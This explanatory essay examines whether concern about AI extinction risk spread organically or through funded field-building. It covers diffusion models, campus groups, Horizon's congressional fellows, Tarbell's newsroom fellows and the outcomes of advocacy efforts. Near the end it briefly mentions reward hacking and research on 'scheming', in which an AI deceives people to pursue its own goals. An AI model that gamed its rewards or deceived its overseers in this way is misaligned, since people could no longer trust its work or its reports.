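The model assumes that people see each other's choices but not their reasons, which is only partly true of AI risk. Yudkowsky and Bostrom published their reasons at great length, and when people can see each other's evidence, enough contrary evidence eventually changes the crowd's choice. The model also allows only two choices. The paper cites a result by Lee that crowds generally reach the right answer when they can choose from a continuous range. Signing an open letter is a yes-or-no choice, but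 people can put the chance of extinction at 2%, 20% or any other figure, so the model probably describes endorsements better than private estimates.

Errors are also less likely to last when new evidence keeps arriving. With p = 0.75, the chance that the crowd is right by the thousandth person is 81% with no public information, 86% with an average of one public clue per thousand people, and 98% with ten. A belief that has lasted through many years of open argument is therefore less likely to be a pure cascade than a month-old one.

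### Thresholds

People may also hold back because acting alone could go badly for them, even when they have made up their minds. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, which is the number or share of other people who must act before that person will.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, so there is only one rioter. The two crowds differ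 by only one step in one person's threshold, but Granovetter noted that a newspaper would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) the share who are acting at time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops once F(r) = r. Strange jumps also occur in more realistic crowds than the one in the square. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the curve widens to a standard deviation of about 12.2. Just beyond that point, the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold hasn't changed.

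The same message can therefore have very different results depending on who receives it. In the crowd that produced one rioter, a leaflet that lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1 adds 99 rioters, but the same leaflet adds none if it lowers another person's threshold from 60 to 59. A researcher who measured how far each leaflet moved its reader would find the same small effect both times. So a huge response isn't evidence of a huge or clever campaign.

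Chance also affects how many people riot. Suppose a city has the even spread of thresholds from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of crowds will contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% will contain one such person but nobody willing to be second. So about half of these crowds produce at most one rioter, although they all come from the same population.

Campaigners can improve their chances by funding more attempts, even when the success of each one depends on luck. Granovetter calculated that if each incident has a 10% chance of growing into a large riot, the chance of no large riot is 90% after one incident and 35% after ten. Similarly, a donor who funds ten independent campaigns, each with a 10% chance of spreading widely, has a 65% chance that at least one will. People will probably remember that one and look for what made it special, even though it had the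 same odds as the others.

The model takes people's thresholds as given, so it leaves out how arguments and evidence affect what people want to do. In its simplest form, it also assumes that people give equal weight to everyone else's actions. Granovetter relaxed this assumption by letting friends count double. Someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 people rioting in a crowd of 100 would normally stay out. But if 15 of that person's 20 friends are rioting, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins in.

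### Complex contagion

One acquaintance is enough to pass on news of a job opening, but may not be enough to persuade someone to join a risky protest. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) call the spread of job news a simple contagion. In a complex contagion, people need contact with at least two others who have already adopted the belief or behaviour, and hearing about it repeatedly from the same person is not enough.

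They give several reasons why people might need more than one source. A strike is worth joining only if enough others join. An odd story is more believable when several people tell it, because they are less likely to have all made it up. A movement seems more legitimate when friends take part, and excitement builds when people gather. Credibility and legitimacy probably matter most for the claim that AI could kill everyone, since it sounds bizarre at first and could embarrass anyone who repeats it.

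Centola and Macy work through the consequences on a ring. Suppose 16 people stand in a circle and each knows the two nearest people on either side. Persons 1 and 2 adopt a belief, and everyone else needs to hear it from two people before adopting it. Person 3 knows both 1 and 2, so adopts it. Person 4 then hears it from 2 and 3, and the belief continues round the circle. Now suppose person 1 also knows person 9, on the far side. A rumour could spread through that one link, but person 9 won't adopt the belief until they hear it from a second person.

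The belief can cross between two neighbourhoods only if they are joined by a wide bridge, meaning several overlapping ties. If a is the number of people someone must hear the belief from before adopting it, the bridge needs at least a(a + 1)/2 ties. That is one tie for a rumour, which needs only one source, three ties when people need two sources and six when they need three. If person 1 drops person 3 as a friend to befriend person 9, person 3 no longer has two believing contacts, and the belief stops spreading in that direction.

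Strange or demanding beliefs therefore spread well in dense communities. Where people's friends also know each other, someone who meets one believer will soon meet a second. The Extropians list and LessWrong fit this description fairly well, because regular members read the same posts and each other's replies. This may explain how the concern lasted for years there while hardly anyone outside took it up. Density helps false beliefs spread in the same way, and people who hear a claim from five friends may forget that all five got it from the same essay.

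*Complex contagions* (2022), a later handbook chapter, reports that things as different as farming equipment and Twitter memberships have often spread geographically, because neighbours tend to have strong, overlapping ties. But wide bridges can also form across long distances, among groups of peers on social media.

Other researchers dispute the advice that seems to follow from Centola and Macy's ring model, in which a person with only one believing contact never adopts the belief. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that if such people occasionally do adopt it, long ties speed up the spread, because each lone convert can start a new cluster. The paper therefore recommends increasing spread by creating long ties instead of introducing friends of friends to each other. For a funder, this is roughly the choice between sending a speaker to a university where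 nobody has heard of the subject and paying for another retreat for people who already know each other. Which option spreads the belief more depends on how often a single book or conversation convinces someone, and that probably varies a lot between people.

### Hidden agreement

What people say can change suddenly even if nobody has changed their mind. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. Kuran calls this preference falsification. A government can therefore seem secure and then collapse when a trivial event makes the opposition look slightly larger. Almost nobody foresees the revolution, though it looks inevitable afterwards. In a conversation with the political writer Yascha Mounk, Kuran added that people dislike hiding what they want because doing so is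 a burden.

In a hypothetical department of ten researchers, nine privately think that AI could be catastrophic. The most willing of the nine will say so once one other person has, the next once two have, and so on, up to the last, who waits for nine. Nobody speaks, so each of them concludes that the others aren't worried. Then a visiting speaker says at a seminar that AI could be catastrophic, and within a week all nine have said so too. A count of public statements would show a rise from 0% to 90% of the department, but an anonymous survey would have found 90% both before and after.

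Krueger's testimony that extinction was long a taboo subject among AI researchers suggests that something like this happened in the field, though it can't show how many people were hiding their views. The theory is too easy to apply in hindsight, because hidden agreement could explain almost any sudden shift. Anonymous surveys from before the shift are the best check. The theory also depends more on details than the simple story suggests. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) had to fill in points that Kuran's account left incomplete before it could test the theory with computer simulations.

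### Availability cascades

Kuran later worked with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on how societies come to fear particular dangers. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It describes an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more it is repeated. Some people repeat the claim because they take other people's alarm as evidence, others because they want to fit in. Either way, the repetition makes the danger come to mind more easily, which leads more people to repeat the claim.

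They illustrate this with an imaginary resident of Love Canal, a neighbourhood near Niagara Falls where buried chemical waste caused a national scare in the late 1970s. At first she thinks the press is overreacting, and she finds neighbours and editorials that agree with her. As the alarm grows, she meets fewer sceptics and starts to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Eventually she joins in, which makes it harder for the remaining sceptics to hold out.

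Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start such cascades by publicising well-chosen incidents and comparing them with past disasters. They may work in government, the media, business or charities. In one common pattern, a pressure group supplies information to members of Congress, who hold hearings at which the group testifies. Journalists then report the hearings to an audience that usually doesn't know who supplied the story.

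But these entrepreneurs aren't necessarily liars. Many of them, "perhaps most, consider their claims of danger more or less real", Kuran and Sunstein write, partly because their friends believe the same things. They give the example of suicide hotlines that encourage news stories about a rise in suicides at Christmas. The suicide rate isn't unusually high then, but people are more willing to donate at the end of the tax year. The publicity is planned and self-interested, but the people who run the hotlines are sincerely trying to save lives, and the donations may save more people than the misleading stories harm.

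A cascade can just as easily amplify a true claim. If second-hand smoke harms many people but anyone who complains about it seems prissy, a campaign might make complaining acceptable when no one person could. People can also ignore a serious danger because nobody around them mentions it, and their own silence then leads others to ignore it. Marc Andreessen, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, rightly concludes in a post called *Availability Cascades* that you can't tell how important a topic is from whether it has set off a cascade or how large the cascade is. This applies to waves of reassurance about AI as well as waves of alarm.

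Kuran and Sunstein identify mistaken scares by comparing public fear with the scientific evidence. Experts disagree so widely about AI that it is much harder to say which level of fear would be a mistake. Publicity can also fail to change behavior. In the early 1980s the American media were full of warnings about AIDS and unprotected gay sex, yet late in the decade a significant share of gay men were still taking potentially fatal risks. Kuran and Sunstein admit that they can't say exactly why some cases depart from the pattern more than others.

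### Broadcasts and chains

A claim can reach a million people because each person tells a few others, or because one person with a million followers posts it. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) devised a measure called structural virality to tell these apart. They draw a tree that connects each person who shared an item to the person they got it from, then average the number of steps between every pair of people in the tree.

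Seven people make 21 different pairs. In a star, one person posts something and the other six repost it directly. The original poster is one step from each of the six, and the 15 pairs of reposters are two steps apart, so the average distance is (6 × 1 + 15 × 2)/21 = 36/21, or about 1.7. In a chain, each person passes the item to the next. Six pairs are one step apart, five are two steps apart, and so on down to one pair six steps apart, so the average distance is 56/21, or about 2.7. The difference grows with the number of people, because the average for a star always stays below 2, while the average for a chain of 1,000 people is about 334.

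Goel and colleagues applied this measure to roughly a billion cases in which someone on Twitter posted a link to a news story, video, image or petition between July 2011 and June 2012. The average tree contained 1.3 people, and only about one in 4,000 reached 100. Those that did ranged from nearly pure stars to long branching trees. But the largest image and video trees, with 10,000 reposts or more, had a median score below 3, which means their popularity came mostly from one big broadcast, even though people would say they had "gone viral". Petitions scored between 7 and 8, perhaps because few accounts with huge followings posted them.

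How fast something grows doesn't show whether it spread by broadcast or from person to person. In one sample of diffusion trees, which map who passed something on to whom, the tree closest to a pure broadcast and the one with the most branching had almost indistinguishable growth curves. A sharp rise in mentions could therefore come from a celebrity's single post or from thousands of private recommendations.

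The shape of the tree also doesn't show who, if anyone, paid for the message to spread. A celebrity may broadcast a warning because they believe it, and a firm could pay thousands of small accounts to pass a message along in a chain that looks natural. The trees record only who shared a link after whom, so they leave out offline conversations and whether anyone believed what they shared. Broadcasting still matters to the question of engineering, because someone with money to spend can court ten people with large audiences much more easily than they can arrange a million conversations.

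### Movements among scholars

The models above could describe the spread of a fashion as well as a belief. Sociologists have also studied how new ideas win a place in universities. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat intellectual change as something close to a social movement, in which people organise to promote a programme that others in their field find contentious. They argue that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the field's main ideas. It is more likely to succeed if it has money, jobs and prestige, and places where members can spend time with possible recruits. It also has to frame its ideas so that they connect with what people in the field already care about.

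The AI safety movement fits the theory's claims about success better than its claim about emergence. Much of the movement grew from mailing lists and a small private institute rather than from complaints by eminent computer scientists, although Bostrom held a position at Oxford from early on.

Some people in the movement knew this theory. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. Frickel told Muehlhauser (2014) that winning ideas are those "whose champions strategically organize support for their projects", and that a good new idea is necessary but not enough. The interview is fair evidence that the movement was studying how to spread its ideas, but this doesn't set the movement apart, because Frickel was describing how science in general works. His book on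 the subject is about scientists who organised to create genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals damage genes.

The theory is also rather loose. Frickel and Gross drew their propositions from selected cases, and Frickel conceded in the interview that single case studies reveal little about the broader forces at work. The theory also predicts that every successful movement will have funders and organisers, so finding them doesn't show whether a movement was engineered or organic.

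### What engineered and organic spread would look like

The models predict some differences between the two kinds of spread, but many of the most visible signs are the same for both.

| Model | Expected if engineered | Expected if organic | Expected either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Promoters court the first prominent endorsers | The first endorsers reach their views separately | Later people copy, and small news can reverse the trend |
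| Thresholds | Action starts where promoters supply the first participants or reduce the cost of joining | Action starts wherever willing people happen to be | Similar groups behave very differently |
| Complex contagion | Funders create the close-knit groups | Groups form first and find money later, if at all | Believers know each other |
| Preference falsification | Promotion makes it safer to speak, or makes silence costly | An unplanned event or a few brave people break the silence | Public statements jump suddenly |
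| Availability cascade | Coverage follows press releases and staged events | Coverage follows incidents that nobody arranged | Repetition makes the danger seem likelier |
| Structural virality | Paid broadcasts, or paid accounts that imitate conversation | Unpaid broadcasts and ordinary conversation | Growth curves look alike |
| Intellectual movements | Recruits and research dry up when the money stops | Unpaid work comes before the money and would outlast it | Leaders, meetings and careful framing |

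So sudden growth, tight clusters of believers and skilled organisers are poor evidence of whether a belief's spread was engineered. Timing is better evidence, and so is a comparison with places the promoters never reached. But a single comparison can mislead. Under Granovetter's model of crowds, two nearly identical towns may react very differently to the same leaflet, so researchers would need to compare many towns.

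Some cases will be both engineered and organic. If a funded campaign prompts people to admit a fear they already had, the campaign engineered the public outcry but not the fear. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 could have prompted such admissions whether or not anyone planned the publicity.

It may also be impossible to say what percentage of a concern was engineered. When people react to each other, the effects of different causes don't simply add up, unlike those of the leaflets and the rain in the invented town below the dam. In the crowd described earlier, a leaflet lowered one person's threshold from 2 to 1 and all 100 people rioted. Without the leaflet there would have been one rioter, so the leaflet accounts for 99 of the 100. But if the person with threshold 2 had been slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 3, the riot would have stopped at two people, so that person's boldness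 accounts for 98 of the same 100 rioters.

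## How the AI safety community recruits, trains and places people

In Centola and Macy's model, a strange belief spreads best among people who know each other well and hear it from several sources. The AI safety movement grew out of groups like that, and donors have since paid to create many more. They fund student clubs, reading courses, fellowships, prizes and jobs. People in the movement call this field-building, the deliberate creation of a research field. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive later wrote that there was little money or status in AI risk when the foundation began to prioritise it in 2016. The Anchorage Daily News reported in July 2023 that the foundation had therefore set out to build a pipeline of young people who would enter top companies and push for change from inside.

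Donors certainly planned and paid for this part of the spread. It is less clear whether the pipeline changes people's minds or mostly finds people who already agree, and whether those who come out of it get the policies they want.

### One community with four meeting places

The fullest outside study is *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, and four colleagues published in the journal First Monday in 2024. Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the team began in 2022 by looking at grants made by the FTX Future Fund. The fund was the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supported effective altruism and whose company soon collapsed. The team interviewed people in the field and studied the places where they exchange ideas. *Epistemic Norms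 for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the result as an ethnography, a study of a group's habits based on close observation.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists, scholars of existential risk and AI safety researchers have merged into one epistemic community, whose moral commitments and ways of producing knowledge strengthen each other. People who join for the company learn the arguments, and those developing the arguments need others to discuss them with. Many recruits had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy, and they tended to read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Ord's *The Precipice*.

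The community is loosely defined, though. Ahmed told the podcast that most interviewees were very earnest, and that some were neither effective altruists nor longtermists. Some even wore effective altruist merchandise while saying that they didn't really identify with the movement and just liked the community. The study's sample is also skewed, because researchers who start from a donor's list of grants will find many funded people and probably miss people like Posner, who reached similar worries alone. The study is therefore better evidence of how the funded community works than of how much of the concern lies outside it.

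The paper examines four places where the community passes on its ideas, one of which is its online forums and career advice. The career organisation 80,000 Hours tells readers to choose problems that are important, tractable and neglected. It offers students with a general wish to do good a ranking of the world's problems and a job board with vacancies that fit. On the forums, writers revise their posts in response to comments. Paul Edwards, a Stanford scholar who studied climate change and nuclear war, told the Anchorage Daily News that this works like peer review but cuts out the academic world.

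Members also make forecasts, and are used to stating their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that advanced AI will end badly. This makes disagreement easier to discuss, but newcomers also learn from it to assume that the outcome can sensibly be given a probability. Much of the criticism from outside the community is about that assumption.

The community's research papers break the fear of AI catastrophe into smaller technical problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits an earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with translating Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's worries into such problems. One of the five it listed was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. An engineer can work on reward hacking without having any view about extinction, so papers like this probably drew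 in people whom the original arguments would have put off.

Prize competitions, the last of the four, pay outsiders to work on the community's questions. In September 2022 the Future Fund announced prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million for work on its basic assumptions about AI (Beckstead, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*). The fund had put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070, and it offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%. A convincing sceptic could therefore earn as much as a convincing pessimist, which is evidence that donors were not simply paying for alarm. But the fund still chose the questions that contestants had to answer.

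FTX went bankrupt that November, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Recruitment and research continued, and Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving after the fund closed. The closure was a poor test of whether recruitment and research depend on funding, however, because ChatGPT came out in the same month and drew far more attention to AI, and Open Philanthropy ran a replacement contest in 2023 with a smaller prize pool and different judges.

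### From a student club to a government post

Gabriel Mukobi was on a gap year from Stanford during the pandemic when he first heard warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. He told the Anchorage Daily News that he found them hard to believe. At the time he cared about animal welfare and wanted to end animal farming. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 rapid progress in AI had made the warnings seem prescient to him.

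That summer Mukobi announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment, and illustrated its plan with a drawing of a tree. The soil represented a broad group of students, and the roots represented the most promising, whom the group would "funnel" up the trunk. He also wrote that the group would avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors", because some academics thought the field disreputable. In September he emailed student mailing lists about a seminar on AI safety that counted for course credit, and offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a half-hour introduction. By the following summer about 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses, and Mukobi was starting a master's degree in computer science.

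Donors had made this route much easier to follow. Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to Edwards and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, to launch the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which supports student research, runs an annual conference and sponsors a student group. Within about 18 months, AI safety groups appeared on some 20 campuses in the United States and Europe. Many of their leaders had a new Open Philanthropy fellowship, which paid undergraduates up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance and up to $100,000 a year for running the group. Members could follow a curriculum that an OpenAI employee had written, and the groups helped them find jobs.

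Others have followed this route to senior positions. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. He then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Remco Zwetsloot earned a doctorate in political science, worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI, and helped launch a Georgetown University think tank whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. He now runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people in government.

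The field is still small. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which compiles figures from other organisations' reports, puts it at the equivalent of 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, of whom 600 did technical work. Technical staff had grown by 21% a year since 2020 and other staff by 30%. At those rates, the field adds roughly 280 people a year. The analysis also puts the cost of each career change at $5,000 to $40,000, depending on the programme, and reports that 37% of the 2022 intake of BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, went on to work full-time in AI safety.

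### Does the pipeline persuade people or collect them?

A figure like 37% doesn't show how many of those people would have entered the field without the course. Suppose a course costs $200,000 and admits 100 people, 37 of whom later work in the field. Each career appears to have cost about $5,400. If 30 of the 37 would have entered the field anyway, the course produced only seven extra careers, at about $28,600 each. The course and its graduates would look the same whether or not those 30 had needed it.

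There is decent evidence that many people are interested in AI risk before the community trains them. Edwards helped design a Stanford class on preventing human extinction in 2018 and expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. Some worried more about AI matching human intelligence and destroying humanity. According to Transformer, many prominent researchers trace their decision to join the field to Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now close to Harvard's. The applicants had not yet taken any MATS classes, so the classes can't have persuaded them.

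Mukobi is a counterexample, since he started out as a sceptic. Even in his case, it is hard to separate the club's influence from that of the progress in AI he was watching at the same time. Luby and Edwards had the same grants, taught the same class and met the same students. Luby came to find the arguments persuasive, while Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat.

Insiders also worry that people accept the conclusion without being persuaded by the argument. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes reading-group members who skim the texts, or notice that they are confused, and still leave believing the conclusion. This looks a lot like an information cascade. Incentives add to the problem, because a recruiter who brings in two people can claim to have doubled their own impact. *Why field builders need more skin in the game* calls this the "classic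 EA pyramid scheme argument" and points out that if everyone followed it, nobody would be left to do the research.

Surveys of entrants can establish where people first heard the argument, what they believed when they arrived and what they had studied. They are much weaker evidence of causes, partly because people are bad at remembering why they changed their minds. Surveys taken before and after a course can also mislead when people drop out. If a course starts with ten believers and ten doubters, and eight of the doubters leave, the share of believers rises from 50% to 83% although nobody has changed their mind.

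*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed people in the field and, to avoid collecting copied opinions, asked them to answer from their own picture of the world and not defer to others. That was sensible, but people often can't tell which of their opinions they borrowed. A lottery would be a better test. An oversubscribed programme could choose at random among applicants it considers equally good, then check several years later how many of the winners and losers believe the arguments and work in the field. Programmes as oversubscribed as MATS have more than enough applicants to do this.

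The related charge of deception has some basis. In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman calls the movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism and says its leaders first attract people with familiar charitable causes. Mukobi's email about the seminar left out who was behind the idea, mentioning neither effective altruism nor longtermism. But it did include the most contentious claim, that failure could mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

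### Fellows in government

Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds and pays for them to work in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks. The training takes about ten weeks, part-time and mostly online, and covers how policy is made and how to write for officials. Fellows and host offices then interview each other, and fellows who match with an office work there for one or two years. Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that fellows usually earn $105,000, or $70,000 if they are recent graduates. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class.

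In October 2023 Politico published an investigation into these placements, which Lazzaro (2023) summarised for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI policy. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's work on AI, relied mainly on three senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who each had a funded fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing advanced AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two congressional committees that were drafting AI rules.

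The arrangement is legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay for such fellows. Critics object to the conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Others fear that fellows steer busy lawmakers towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies now.

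Horizon answers that it takes no policy positions, that host offices decide what fellows work on, and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. It says it refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. It has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have written against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Lazzaro called the influence covert. That seems too strong, because Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, though few voters would think to look them up.

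These replies deal well with the charge that Horizon gives orders, but less well with selection, because a donor who pays for AI expertise gets more attention for AI whatever each fellow thinks about it. Zwetsloot openly describes selecting for another trait, a willingness to live on a public salary in the long run. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* claims that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, but Horizon had chosen people who wanted to stay.

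Student organisers also founded think tanks. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that Eric Gastfriend, who had helped to found Harvard's effective altruism group, was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. Daniel Colson, who had once worked on a project to start such a group at every college, founded the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Within a few months it had met two dozen lawmakers, and Axios and Vox covered its polls. A third group, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was funded by a think tank that Open Philanthropy had given $2.7 million to study AI governance. The founders and funders of the three groups had a lot of history in common, so the groups' similar concerns were not three separate signs of alarm, though they might look that way.

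### Reporters in newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism does something similar for the press. Its fellows take a ten-week course and then spend nine months at a newsroom such as Bloomberg, the Guardian or Time. For 2026 it offered early-career fellows $60,000 to $80,000 and senior fellows $90,000 to $110,000, according to *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026). In an appeal for another $6.4 million, the center said it planned to expand from 16 fellows a year to 20 and double its grants for individual stories to $800,000 a year.

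Late in 2025 OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a story by a Tarbell fellow. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's funders (Roush 2025, *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*). Tarbell told Semafor that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what fellows write (*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). Even the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical article, notes that host newsrooms fact-check fellows' work as they do everyone else's.

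A more hostile account, Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, takes its title from the average amount Tarbell's grants pay per article. Tarbell says that donors have no involvement in the journalism, that its staff don't see articles before publication, and that every funded article discloses the grant. Dossier doubts that this keeps the coverage independent, because a panel, or Tarbell's staff if the panel disagrees, still chooses which proposals to fund. This is a fair point, and Tarbell is open about its interest in the subject. In its appeal, Tarbell says it wants every major newsroom to have reporters who understand the "societal-scale risks" of advanced AI. It told effective altruists that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals".

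An editorial firewall can keep funders from influencing individual stories, but their money can still leave a newspaper with more stories about AI risk than it would have paid for itself. This is a fairly pure form of agenda-setting, though it is weaker than control over what reporters conclude. Some newsrooms would also otherwise have had nobody with the time to learn the subject. AI companies fund newspapers too. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft put up $10 million in cash and software credits for local newspapers, though the project's fellows work on the newspapers' business rather than covering AI.

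### What the policy groups asked for and what they got

In the main American cases from 2023 to 2026, think tanks and people in funded placements had mixed success in getting the AI policies they asked for. If they controlled AI policy, most of their requests should have succeeded.

| Request | Who pressed for it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits on selling AI chips to China | Several think tanks, along with national security hawks | The government tightened them in October 2023, but Trump allowed sales of more powerful chips in December 2025 |
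| Federal reporting rules for the largest models | Analysts at the RAND Corporation, among others | President Biden ordered them in October 2023, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| A federal licensing system for advanced AI | Center for AI Policy | Congress had not passed one by December 2026 |
| California's SB 1047, with safety tests and legal liability for large developers | The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, among others | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
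| California's SB 53, with published safety plans and incident reports | Secure AI Project, among others | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| The GAIN AI Act, which would put American chip buyers ahead of foreign ones | Supporters of export controls | The Senate added it to a defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version in December 2025 |

Advocates did best where they had powerful allies or asked for less. Effective altruists and national security hawks both wanted chip controls, for partly different reasons. SB 1047 failed, and SB 53 passed a year later without the liability rules that companies had fought hardest. The two federal successes came from a presidential administration rather than Congress, and the next president reversed one and weakened the other.

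Even here, it is hard to tell how much the funded groups caused. Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, told staff in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed" new export controls and a coming White House action. This fits Muehlhauser's view that people working behind the scenes won the chip controls. But both men had reasons to think well of the work, and the hawks might have obtained similar controls anyway. It is also unclear whether a Horizon fellow shaped the GAIN AI Act. The Washington Examiner reported that Senator Jim Banks introduced the bill while hosting the fellow, but his office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had influenced it.

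The Senate's AI roadmap of May 2024 is a better test of the fellows' influence. Senators Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young wrote it, and three of them had hosted the fellows in Politico's report. Frazier (2024) writes in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the roadmap made headlines for its focus on innovation. If the fellows had taken over those offices, it should have been mainly about catastrophe. The fellows may have had something to do with its section on safeguarding against AI risks, but nobody knows what the same senators would have written without them.

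The Center for AI Policy ran out of money. It was unusual in openly lobbying Congress about catastrophic risk and in drafting a full licensing law. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional aides, briefed more than 150 of them at events, and endorsed about a dozen bills. Three times, congressional offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, for example to give a safety office more powers. These edits are modest, but they are some of the clearest evidence of influence in this area, because readers can compare the text before and after.

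The center closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. People who worked there blamed hiring mistakes as well as donors who preferred research, and estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. Some donors feared that clumsy lobbying would turn the subject into a partisan fight. So the largest funders were not trying to produce as much lobbying in Washington as they could. But they had a lot of power over which versions of the warning reached Congress, since the center had held 406 meetings and still closed when a handful of donors were unconvinced.

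### The charge of insularity

Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that trains, pays and publishes its own recruits and judges their work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* draws on their study to warn of a "monoculture", in which everybody trusts the same people and makes the same mistakes. *Whose Safety?* adds that the safety rules AI companies publish come from inside this group, not from democratic debate or the communities the technology affects.

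People close to the field say much the same. Transformer, a publication launched by the Tarbell Center and funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, describes researchers who live with, date and employ each other in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. To join the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the technical debate takes place, people need the trust of existing members, and a job in the field isn't enough. When Krueger asked researchers why they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

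The clearest example of possible herding is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how an AI model's internal parts produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leadership and associated donors. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers keep rediscovering existing methods. A group of researchers raised a similar worry about work on "scheming", in which an AI system deceives people in pursuit of its own goals. They compared it to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into what the animals did. They wanted stricter evidence because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

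Defenders reply that closeness saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Hiring someone you know is also quicker than vetting a stranger. Academic review in machine learning is in such poor shape that a leading conference had to condemn reviewers who hand the work to ChatGPT. For about a decade, hardly anyone outside the community would work on the subject, so its members had almost no one else to work with. Open Philanthropy's spokesman Mike Levine said of the funding that the risks were getting too little attention from others because people saw them as speculative.

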